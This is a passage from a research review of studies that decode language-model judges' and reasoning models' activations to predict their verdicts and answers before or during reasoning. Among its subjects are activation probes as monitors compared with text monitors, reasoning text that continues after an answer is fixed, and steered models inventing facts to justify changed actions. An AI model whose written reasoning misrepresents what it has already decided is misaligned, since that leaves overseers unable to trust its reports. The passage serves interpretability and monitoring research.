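The differences between the two questions are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the expression subspace is the second axis. We can find this axis without knowing which answers are right. Removing it leaves the direction (0.6, 0), which gives the same readout under both questions, while the original direction's readout changes sign.

In the real models, the subspace typically had eight dimensions and contained about half of the readout direction's squared length. Jang and colleagues estimated the subspace from several answer formats and from negated questions on two other tasks, then tested it on the negated correctness question. The original readout's AUROC fell from 0.815 on the ordinary question to 0.650 on the negated one. The corrected readout reached 0.802 on the negated question, close to the 0.805 of a readout trained on that question.

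For Qwen2.5-14B on a set of trivia questions, the original readout fell to 0.174, so it mostly ranked the answers backwards, while the corrected one scored 0.829. A simpler correction that used labelled examples in two answer formats averaged 0.794 under negation. The expression subspace's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer labels.

All these scores measure agreement with the benchmark. To get closer to the model's own judgment, the researchers also trained a readout on its "Yes" and "No" verdicts. They then applied the readout under the negated question and tested how well it predicted the model's verdict on the ordinary question. The median AUROC was 0.354 without the correction and 0.925 with it. When the model's two verdicts implied opposite judgments, the corrected readout still predicted the verdict on the ordinary question, with a median AUROC of 0.953.

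Jang and colleagues conclude that the model retains the judgment and fails only to express it. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the question and answer are the same under both instructions, so any feature of them that predicts the original verdict will be present in both runs, whether or not it amounts to a judgment.

The paper's AUROCs of 0.741, 0.812 and 0.818, mentioned earlier, come from decoders trained separately at three positions in the prompt. For comparison, the researchers also applied the first decoder, unchanged, at the two later positions.

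| Position | Refitted readout | Fixed readout from the first position |
|---|---|---|
| End of the proposed answer | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| After the judgment question | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| Just before the verdict | 0.818 | 0.730 |

Correctness becomes easier to decode after the model receives the question, but a readout trained on activations from before the question performs slightly worse afterward. Someone using only that readout could wrongly conclude that the model's assessment had deteriorated. This happened within a few lines of prompt, and activations can change far more over a reasoning trace.

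The readout's accuracy also depends on the layer. Halfway through the network, the readout scored between 0.781 and 0.786 under the ordinary question, the negated question and an instruction where "No" means correct. At 90% of depth, it scored 0.813 under the ordinary question but only 0.632 and 0.648 under the other two. A middle layer is slightly less accurate under the ordinary question but much less sensitive to the form of the verdict, so it may be better for tracking a judge before it starts to formulate its answer.

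To test for a causal effect, Jang and colleagues added the uncorrected direction to the activations at 75% of the model's depth. Adding one standard deviation raised the logit of the reply meaning "correct", relative to the one meaning "incorrect", by 2.39 in the Yes/No format, by 1.30 when "A" meant correct, and by 0.46 when "B" did. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels changed the logit difference by at most 0.005.

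The change in actual verdicts was much smaller. Moving from one standard deviation below to one above increased the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points in the Yes/No format and by 4.3 and 2.7 points in the letter formats. At 90% depth, the effect reversed when "B" meant correct. The intervention links the readout direction to the verdict, but it doesn't test the corrected direction, which is supposed to represent the judgment alone.

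### Human preferences that the verdicts miss

Mukherjee and Sitaram conducted the largest study of judges' activations, with 50 judge models and eight sets of answer pairs. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the more polished answer is the worse one, the judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even after the researchers averaged over both answer orders to cancel position bias. 72% of the judges scored below chance, although the median judge reached 89% on LLMBar's easy comparisons.

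Probes trained on human labels averaged 84.6% accuracy from the same judges' activations, or 68.6% after the correction for surface features described earlier. A subset with balanced lengths gave nearly the same result, 68.4% for the probes and 48.2% for the verdicts.

These probes predict which answer people preferred, not which answer the judge will choose. A perfect decoder of the judges' verdicts would agree with the human labels exactly as often as the verdicts do, 45.6% of the time. The 84.6% figure means that a classifier can learn human preferences from the activations, not that the judge reaches the right conclusion and then states the wrong one.

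The advantage is also far from universal. The table shows accuracy against human labels, with verdicts averaged over both orders. The length column shows the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is the answers' length.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Probe | Probe minus verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 | +0.223 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 | +0.390 |
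| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 | +0.064 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 | +0.059 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 | +0.015 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 | +0.003 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 | +0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 | −0.027 |

The probe's large gains over the verdict are on the two benchmarks where length best predicts the label. On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the label, the probe does no better than the verdict, and on HH-RLHF it does worse. On RewardBench 2, the length classifier beats the probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a rank correlation of 0.90 between how well length predicts the label and how much a simpler probe gains over single-order verdicts. They argue that reading activations helps when surface features mislead the judge's output. The surface controls support this for LLMBar, but the fall from 84.6%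 to 68.6% also means much of the headline gain there came from features such as length.

The probes depend heavily on the data they were trained on. A probe trained on LLMBar failed when the researchers applied it unchanged to RewardBench 2, and one trained on several datasets gained only about three points on a dataset it had not seen. Transfer between judges was a little better on LLMBar, where a probe trained on 49 judges raised the remaining judge's agreement with people by 7.7 points on average, without any labels from that judge. The same approach slightly lowered agreement on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

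The researchers also predicted that probes would not help judges that score one answer at a time, because such judges have no competing answer whose length or position could mislead them. Results on two sets of human ratings in Indian languages were consistent with this prediction, but they only weakly support the explanation because the judges may have been unable to do the task. Neither the judges' scores nor the readouts had any real correlation with the human ratings (all correlations were between −0.053 and +0.017, with 80 items per set).

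A probe is one of several ways to get better evaluations. With the same 256 human labels, a light form of fine-tuning raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 0.550 to 0.724, while the probe reached 0.634. In another comparison, with 3,349 labels and one 24B judge, the probe scored 0.753 and full fine-tuning scored 0.659, though the researchers did not optimize the fine-tuning recipe. The probe has the advantage of leaving the judge unchanged.

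### Through the layers at one token

Mukherjee and Sitaram also ask at which layer the activations begin to determine the verdict. They follow a single token, the one before the verdict, from the early layers to the late ones. Following a verdict through the reasoning would require looking at many tokens, so their depth figures don't show how early in a trace the judge reaches its verdict.

Their main tool is patching. They run the judge on a pair of answers, then again with the answers swapped. At one layer, they copy the last token's activation from the swapped run into the original run, let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the verdict changes. They try ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and record the shallowest depth at which most verdicts change. The median depth was 58% of the way through the network, whereas the logit lens didn't match the final verdict until 91%.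 In a 36-layer model, these depths are about layers 21 and 33.

Patching worked at an earlier layer than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. A middle layer can therefore contain enough information to determine the verdict, in a form that later layers use but the lens can't decode. Failing to find a verdict with the lens at a middle layer is thus weak evidence that none is there. Two other results also point to the middle of the network. Zhou and colleagues' strictness direction had its strongest effect around layer 22 of 36 (61% of depth), and Jang and colleagues could decode correctness well at half depth.

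The 58% figure doesn't establish when the judge decides, even within a single token. Later layers can use attention to collect information from earlier tokens, which the patch leaves unchanged. A patch at an early layer can therefore fail even if the judge already has a preference stored at one of those tokens. The patch also replaces the whole activation, so it can't identify which part changed the verdict. The estimate is coarse because it relies on ten depths and small samples. For judges that rate a single answer, the corresponding depth was 90% to 100%.

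Other interventions help locate the sources of the biases. Switching off a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%. Removing a direction that represents length changed a measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but didn't make the judges agree with people more often. Steering along bias directions changed about 67% of verdicts.

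A common shortcut ranks a model's components by how much each adds directly to the verdict logits. In these experiments, that ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effect of removing the components. About 82% of the effect under study passed through other components first, and the shortcut doesn't count that part.

Mukherjee and Sitaram show that a probe can decode human preferences from a judge's activations, and that changing the activations can change the verdict. They state that they are not claiming the judge uses the direction their probe finds. Across judges, how early in the layers the verdict changed had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much the probe helped, so the two measurements seem to capture different properties.

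### Vulnerable code and its fix

A judge can also give two cases the same verdict even though its activations differ in a relevant way. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tested this with five open models, from 7 to 33 billion parameters, that review code for security flaws. Wiryadi trained the probes on Python functions before and after a fix, covering four types of weakness. He chose each model's layer, penalty and method of combining tokens by cross-validation, keeping all the code from one project in the same fold, and then froze the probe.

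The main test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each of which developers had fixed by changing a single function. The probe scored the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 61% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval was above 50% for every model, though sometimes only barely.

When the models wrote a verdict, they gave the same one for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases and identified both correctly in only 1% to 13%. This is partly a threshold problem. A model that assigns "yes, vulnerable" a probability of 0.7 for the vulnerable version and 0.6 for the other ranks them correctly but answers "yes" to both. Wiryadi therefore also ranked the versions by the model's probability of "yes". When the models reasoned before the verdict, this ranking was correct in 45% to 58% of cases.

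The probe did better than these probabilities for all five models, but after reasoning the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. The comparison after reasoning may also be slightly biased toward the probe, because a judge that has just written its conclusion can give the verdict token a probability so close to 1 that it provides little basis for ranking.

Wiryadi's probe is fully a fixed decoder, and it worked on types of weakness absent from its training data. But it predicts whether the code is vulnerable, not whether the reviewer will say so, and it gives one score per function instead of a trajectory. The probe beat chance by 11 to 17 points, but fixes often add lines, so code length could explain some of that lead. A length-only classifier like Mukherjee and Sitaram's would be a useful baseline. In preliminary runs on weaknesses found mainly in C and C++,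 the probe did no better than chance.

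## How early can the outcome be read in other reasoning models?

Much of the research that applies a decoder throughout a reasoning trace uses models that answer questions, solve problems or choose actions. How early the decoder can predict the outcome can vary widely between tasks. For some tasks it can do so before the first word of reasoning, while for others it does no better than a classifier given only the prompt until the reasoning is almost over. None of these models acts as a judge, so the results don't show when judges reach their verdicts.

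### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a broad exam that mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve. The researchers used attention probes, forced answers, and a text monitor to predict each model's own final answer from part of its reasoning. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial reasoning and either predicted which option the model would choose or replied that it couldn't tell yet.

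The researchers trained these fixed probes on MMLU-Redux and used them unchanged on GPQA-Diamond. Averaged over all positions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time on held-out MMLU-Redux questions and 67.8% on GPQA-Diamond. A probe trained on random labels scored 28.2% on MMLU-Redux, which is about chance. The researchers report the layer that did best on the test questions, which inflates the figures slightly but can't explain the 60-point gap between the two probes on MMLU-Redux.

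On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. On the hard ones, all three started much less accurate and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. A difference near zero means the two rise at about the same rate.

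| Model | Difference in slope, MMLU-Redux | Difference in slope, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is strong for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for gpt-oss-120b. The measure also doesn't count a constant gap between the probe and the monitor, so a probe could stay ahead by the same amount throughout and still get a value of zero.

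The monitor is an easy baseline to beat because its instructions forbid it to solve the question. Anyone who knows the answer to an easy exam question can usually predict a strong model's answer without seeing its activations. The probe's early lead therefore shows that the reasoning text doesn't yet reveal the answer, but the answer may still be predictable from the prompt.

A question's difficulty also depends on the model. For smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe's average accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters and 73.4% at 32 billion. With the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The small model may have to work through questions that the large one can answer almost at once.

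A linear probe that read one token at a time reached 31.9% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1, barely above chance. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model's answer isn't readable at every token.

### Changes of mind and stopping early

If reasoning sometimes changes the outcome, the readout should change when the text switches answers. In one DeepSeek-R1 trace, the question was what a command prints in Python 3, but the command was written in Python 2 style. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer was about 90% until the model considered the difference between the versions at step 38, and then both the text and the readout switched.

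Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark every step where the reasoning backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden realisation. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These traces had 20 such moments per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the others. The abstract says these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence, which overstates a roughly twofold difference.

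The timing was less consistent. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a 20% change in the probe's confidence as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially with the window size and threshold. The point where the model writes that it is changing its mind is therefore a poor guide to exactly when the probe's confidence changes.

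The researchers also used the probe to stop the reasoning early and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and again kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively. So even on the hard questions, where the reasoning seems to matter most, much of it came after the probe could predict the answer.

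### Readouts before the first word of reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked only at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They studied five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which were trained to follow instructions but not specially trained to reason. For each of four yes-or-no tasks, they trained a difference-of-means probe on 500 questions to predict the model's final answer and tested it on 500 more. They shuffled which answer was option A, so the probe had to predict the answer's meaning rather than its letter.

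The averages below cover all five models. The middle column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models gained by reasoning.

| Task | Gain from reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | +1.2 | 0.996 |
| Is this statement about sports plausible? | +9.4 | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | +9.7 | 0.748 |

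Cox and colleagues point out that the probe is weakest where reasoning helps most, which suggests that the models work out those answers as they write. The pattern is only approximate. Reasoning helped almost equally on the sports and logic tasks, but the probe's AUROCs on them are far apart. On the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the highest AUROC (0.878), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest (0.688).

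When the researchers replaced the reasoning text with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model, even though those answers had been almost perfectly readable beforehand.

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. In all cases this flipped more answers than adding a random perpendicular direction of the same length. Random directions could flip about half the answers, as expected if the model loses track of the problem and guesses. An earlier abstract of the work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, said that steering flipped over 50% of answers, which would be weak evidence without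 the comparison to random directions. The newer version says only that steering "often" flips answers.

Some steered models invented facts to fit the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct reasons but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Because the researchers also steered the tokens where the model states its answer, part of the effect may come from pushing the model directly towards "yes" or "no". In the one reasoning model they tried, they could decode the answer to some extent but could rarely change it.

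### Choosing whether to use a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome could be read early in two models trained to reason, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of software tools, and the outcome was whether it went on to call a tool. The researchers read activations at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it, and fitted a separate logistic probe for each position and layer.

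Before the first reasoning token, the best layer's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning. It may also occur because the first and last positions are fixed markers, while the token at 5% can be any word. The early and late probes agreed in over 80% of cases. Since the late probe was almost always right, the early probe predicted the wrong action in up to a fifth of cases.

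The main results don't include a classifier that reads only the prompt, which could do very well on these benchmarks. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, which makes a tool call unlikely regardless of the model's reasoning. The other benchmark, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), combines a set of requests that match the available tools with a set that don't. An early probe could succeed by detecting which kind of request the model received.

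The researchers then computed a difference-of-means direction between "tool" and "no tool" before the reasoning, and added or subtracted it throughout the run. The table shows how often this changed the model's action at the strongest setting. Each figure is based on 100 test cases.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
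| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no actions, so the effect is specific to the tool direction. However, as in the experiments by Cox and colleagues, the steering continued while the model produced its final action and may have influenced that step directly.

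Steering usually made the reasoning longer. When it failed to suppress a tool call by Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the reasoning averaged 2.3 times its normal length. When steering did change the action, the text often included an excuse for the new one. For example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Two language models classified the changed responses. They agreed on 58 of the tool calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and classified 53 of those as relying on invented facts, settings or intentions.

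### A choice that becomes readable at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found nearly the opposite pattern. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Without reasoning, it could barely distinguish the two cases and spoke in 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first.

The researchers refitted a single-token logistic probe at each position to predict the model's decision. They chose the layer using only the training data, and compared only conversations of the same kind so the probe couldn't succeed by telling types of conversation apart. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on the words of the input alone.

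| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Input text only | 0.631 |
| Activation before reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activation at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

Through three quarters of the reasoning, any advantage the probe had over the text baseline was within the uncertainty. Each test split had only about 59 of the 196 cases, so a modest early signal could easily go unnoticed. The baseline's input didn't include the reasoning, so the probe's high score at the end may partly reflect a conclusion the model had already written.

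Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to answer directly, without reasoning. A probe on that version reached an AUROC of 0.997 at the same prompt position, compared with 0.621 for its text baseline. With the same base model, the decision can therefore be readable at the prompt or only after reasoning, depending on how the model is trained and run.

In the reasoning version, the kind of situation was readable early. A probe could tell which of five reasons for speaking the conversation offered, such as a factual error or an undefined term, with 50.6% accuracy before the reasoning and 33.5% after it. Guessing would give 20%, and probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 29%. The model seems to identify the situation before it determines what to do about it.

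Mendi and Bent tested how the reasoning text influences the decision by keeping only the first half and forcing the model to decide. Many decisions differed from those it made with its full reasoning, but even more differed when they used meaningless filler of the same length instead. So the first half carries some information that matters to the decision, although the single-token probe detects almost nothing at that point.

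Most of the experiments used three-line versions of the conversations, and a probe trained on those performed near chance on full conversations. New probes trained on full conversations again read the decision much more accurately after the reasoning than before it. Even before the reasoning, though, they did modestly better than the text baseline, so exactly when the decision becomes readable depends on the format.

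### What the shape of a trajectory adds

A single readout can look weak even when the full series of readouts is informative. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* uses fixed probes on seven reasoning models to predict two labels: whether the final response is harmful and whether the answer to a math problem is wrong.

For harmful responses, a probe that read only the last token had a mean AUROC of 0.720. Using the running maximum described earlier raised the mean to 0.925, and using a running average of the activations raised it to 0.913. The single-token readout changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is nearly useless for tracking the prediction as the reasoning proceeds. Language models that read the reasoning text and predicted whether the response would be harmful scored between 0.66 and 0.88, depending on the reader and the model under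 study.

The researchers then trained a second classifier on features of the trajectory, such as its slope, variance and final value. For harmfulness, they tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the ordinary probe scored below 0.70, the second classifier improved the score by 0.217 on average. Some of this gain may come from learning whether to reverse the probe's ranking. On one dataset, the probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307, so reversing its ranking would give 0.693. The second classifier reached 0.802 without any training on that dataset, so the trajectory's shape probably helps too.

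Predictions of harmful responses improved steadily as the classifier saw more of the reasoning, while predictions of mathematical errors were nearly at their best after the first 5%. The most useful features for predicting harmful responses described where the trajectory ended, and the most useful ones for predicting errors described how much the readout fluctuated. But the classifier also uses readouts from the prompt, so it may partly detect hard problems, on which errors are more likely, before the model has made any mistake.

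### Reading through the model's own output layers

For their main measurements in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which needs no trained probe. They applied it after each step in nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They counted a model as committed to the correct answer if the lens gave that answer a probability above 0.3, then checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text. For example, in a ten-step trace, the probability might pass 0.3 at step 3 and stay above it, while the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The lens and the text then differ at steps 3 to 7, five of the ten steps, so the alignment is 50%.

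Alignment averaged 61.9% across all models and problem sets. The lowest was 4.4%, for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task called ProsQA, and the highest was 91.6%, for a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On GPQA-Diamond, alignment was between 69% and 82% for every model.

Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated" steps, where the model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing. Two experiments suggest that the text of many such steps isn't needed. Replacing it had almost no effect on accuracy, and stopping the reasoning at one of these steps gave 7.8 percentage points higher accuracy than stopping at a random step.

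But the main measure has serious weaknesses as evidence of early commitment. The category requires only a mismatch and a nearly constant readout, so it could also include steps where the text has mentioned the answer and the lens misses it. In 85% of these events, the lens did not lock onto the answer two or more steps before the text stated it. The text check also looks only for the answer's first appearance, so a trace that lists all the options could count as having reached the correct one. And the scores vary in ways that are hard to attribute to reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 scored 89.5% at 7 billion parameters, 19.3% at 14 billion and 89.7% at 32 billion. Differences in how the models format their answers seem a likelier cause than the 14-billion-parameter model settling on answers at a very different point from the other two.

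The lens may also miss answers that are present in the activations. Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into another prompt so that the model can describe what the activation contains. At middle layers the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps, and in essentially all the rest only Patchscopes found the answer.

In a causal test, the researchers removed or reversed the part of the activation that points towards the answer token. For a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 on ProsQA, this changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases. That test used only 20 questions, and the figure comes from the most effective of the intervention strengths and layers they tried.

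The design of some models makes this kind of reading more reliable. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that reasons without words. It passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Because it was trained with varying numbers of passes, its output layers can turn the activation after any pass into the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

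Cui and Ye ran 30 passes on 260 four-option questions, each with the options in 25 different orders. At first the model spread probability fairly evenly over the options. Then one option began to lead, usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. The model either stayed with that option or switched. For example, when asked what kind of animal a starfish is, it leaned towards "fish" before settling on "echinoderm".

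A switch counted only if one answer led for at least three passes and a different final answer then led for at least three. This happened in 32% of cases, and 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer. In 72% of them, the abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar to the question, well above the one third expected if the three wrong answers were equally likely.

The researchers also replaced the plausible wrong answers with obviously unrelated ones. The model explored for 54% more passes on average with the plausible options than with the unrelated ones. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes. These results link difficulty to timing more directly than a comparison between benchmarks does, because the question stays the same. However, they come from one small model, and all the passes happen before the model outputs a single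 token, so they don't correspond to steps in a written trace.

### What separates early readouts from late ones

The studies differ in so many ways that their timings can't be compared directly.

| Models and outcome | Decoder | Main comparison | When the outcome becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, exam answer | Fixed attention probe | Monitor that reads the reasoning | Before reasoning on easy questions, gradually on hard ones |
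| Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, yes or no | Linear probe at one position | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Before reasoning, less clearly for logic |
| Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, tool or no tool | Linear probe, refitted at each position | Readouts at other positions | Before reasoning, with a dip soon after |
| Qwen3-8B, speak or stay silent | Linear probe, refitted at each position | Classifier that reads the input | In the last quarter of the reasoning |
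| Seven reasoning models, harm or error | Fixed probe with pooling | Language models that read the reasoning (for harm) | Gradually for harm, almost at once for errors |
| Nine models, correct answer | Fixed logit lens | Tuned lens and Patchscopes | Varies greatly with the problem set |
| Huginn-0125, one of four options | The model's own output layers | Easier and unanswerable versions | Later when the wrong options are plausible |

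Task difficulty, in the sense of how much a particular model needs its reasoning, explains much of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 could often give its exam answers immediately, but without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B could hardly choose when to speak. Researchers could sort a judge's comparisons by whether its verdict without reasoning matches its final verdict, and expect the final verdict to become readable later where the two differ. However, an outcome can be partly readable in advance even when reasoning greatly improves accuracy, as with Gemma 2 9B on the logic task.

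Few of the studies measure how well the prompt alone predicts the outcome, although this may matter just as much. Mendi and Bent's text classifier accounts for nearly all of their early signal. If a similar classifier could predict tool calls with an AUROC of 0.95, we would learn little about Qwen3-4B's and GLM-Z1-9B's decisions from their early readouts. Those readouts would be much more impressive if the classifier reached only 0.65.

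The choice of decoder can also affect how early the outcome seems readable in a given trace. Single-token probes worked well at fixed markers, such as the last token of the prompt or the end of the reasoning. They did badly at arbitrary tokens in between, both in DeepSeek-R1 and in the models studied for harmful responses, where decoders that combine several tokens succeeded. Mendi and Bent's flat readouts at 25%, 50% and 75% come from the same kind of probe and position that failed elsewhere. Running an attention probe and a text classifier on the same traces would show whether Qwen3-8B's choice really is unreadable until the end.

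## Does an early readout mean that the model has decided?

Suppose a decoder correctly predicts a judge model's final verdict 90% of the time, using the judge's activations after the first fifth of its reasoning. The judge may have already decided, with the remaining text making no difference, but the decoder could also be this accurate for other reasons. The prompt alone may be enough to predict the verdict, the decoder may have learned where reasoning of this kind usually leads, or the trace may already state the verdict.

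Testing whether an early readout means that the judge has decided requires a measurable definition of "decided". A reasonable one is that the judge would give this verdict if it had to answer now, and that the rest of its reasoning won't change the verdict. A decoder trained on final verdicts estimates the judge's final verdict, so it doesn't directly measure what the judge would answer now.

Being able to predict a model's verdict isn't enough to show that the model has decided. The judges that Shaik and colleagues studied always pick the most probable next token, so the prompt determines the whole trace, including the verdict. Anyone with a copy of such a judge could run it on the same prompt and know the verdict before the original generated any text. If this predictability counted as having decided, these judges would always have decided before they started reasoning, even on problems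 they can only solve by working through them. An early readout is interesting because a very simple function, such as a linear probe, can predict the verdict without working through the problem.

### When the prompt predicts the verdict

Before the judge begins to reason, a probe can predict the verdict from a feature of the prompt, such as which answer is longer. To check for this, the probe can be compared with a text-only baseline, a classifier that reads only the text so far. In Mendi and Bent's study, the baseline accounted for nearly all of the probe's early success.

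The baseline has to be reasonably strong. A classifier that counts words will miss an obvious factual error in answer B, and a probe could then beat it just because the judge's activations contain more information about the answers than word counts do. A small language model fine-tuned to predict the verdict from the prompt would be a stronger baseline.

Even a strong baseline can't show that the judge is undecided. If the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and the answers are 4 and 5, the verdict is easy to predict from the prompt, and the judge probably also reaches it immediately. When the baseline matches the probe, the probe's early success is no longer evidence that the judge has decided, but the judge may still have done so. Finding out requires asking the judge for its verdict at that step.

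### A good forecast can misreport the present

Suppose the probe gives the same readout, 0.9 for A, 20% of the way through the reasoning on 100 similar comparisons. Researchers cut each trace at that point and make the judge answer immediately, then let it finish the original trace.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced verdict at 20% | 55 | 45 |
| Final verdict | 90 | 10 |

The probe learned to predict final verdicts, and its 0.9 is exactly right as a forecast. But it badly overstates how much the judge favors A at 20% of the reasoning, because the judge would choose A only 55% of the time if stopped there. At least 35 of the 100 verdicts must change between that point and the end. If all ten comparisons that end in B had first given A, 55 verdicts would change.

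A probe could predict A while the judge still leans towards B. This could happen if B reads better but contains an arithmetic slip that the judge usually finds when it checks the calculation. The early activations may encode only that one answer is polished and the other is plain, with a long calculation. If the judge mostly chose A for such pairs in the probe's training data, the probe can learn to predict A from those features.

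Forcing a verdict at several steps shows when the lean changes. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) does this with models that answer questions. It samples five forced answers every 30 tokens and measures the share that match the final answer. In the example above, this share would average between 0.45 and 0.65 at the 20% point, depending on how many verdicts change, although the probe reads 0.9 throughout. The prompt stays in the context during these tests, so an early match doesn't mean that the partial reasoning produced the answer.

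A second decoder trained on forced verdicts would ideally output 0.55 on these comparisons. Once someone has collected the forced verdicts, training both decoders on the same activations is an easy way to distinguish how the judge currently leans from the verdict it will probably reach.

### An exact forecast cannot predict its own revision

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) works out the difference mathematically for models that solve mathematics problems. In the paper, "verdict" means the probability that the model's final answer will be correct, not a judge's decision, and "commitment" means the probability that the answer it would give now is correct. The same mathematics applies to a judge if we replace "the answer is correct" with "the judge's verdict is A". The paper's "verdict" then becomes the forecast, and its "commitment" becomes the present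 lean.

Let Y be 1 if the final verdict is A and 0 if it is B, and let F_t be everything the judge has read and written up to step t. The exact forecast is

f_t = P(Y = 1 | F_t)

and it satisfies

E[f_(t+1) | F_t] = f_t

The current forecast therefore equals the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Suppose the forecast is 0.7 and the next value can only be 0.9 or 0.3. If p is the chance of 0.9, then 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.7, so p is 2/3 and the chance of 0.3 is 1/3.

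Counting traces shows why. Of 300 traces with a forecast of 0.7, 210 end in A. If the forecast then rises to 0.9 for 200 of them and falls to 0.3 for the other 100, 180 of the first group and 30 of the second end in A, which is still 210. If the two moves were equally likely, only 60% of the traces would end in A, and the original forecast of 0.7 would have been wrong.

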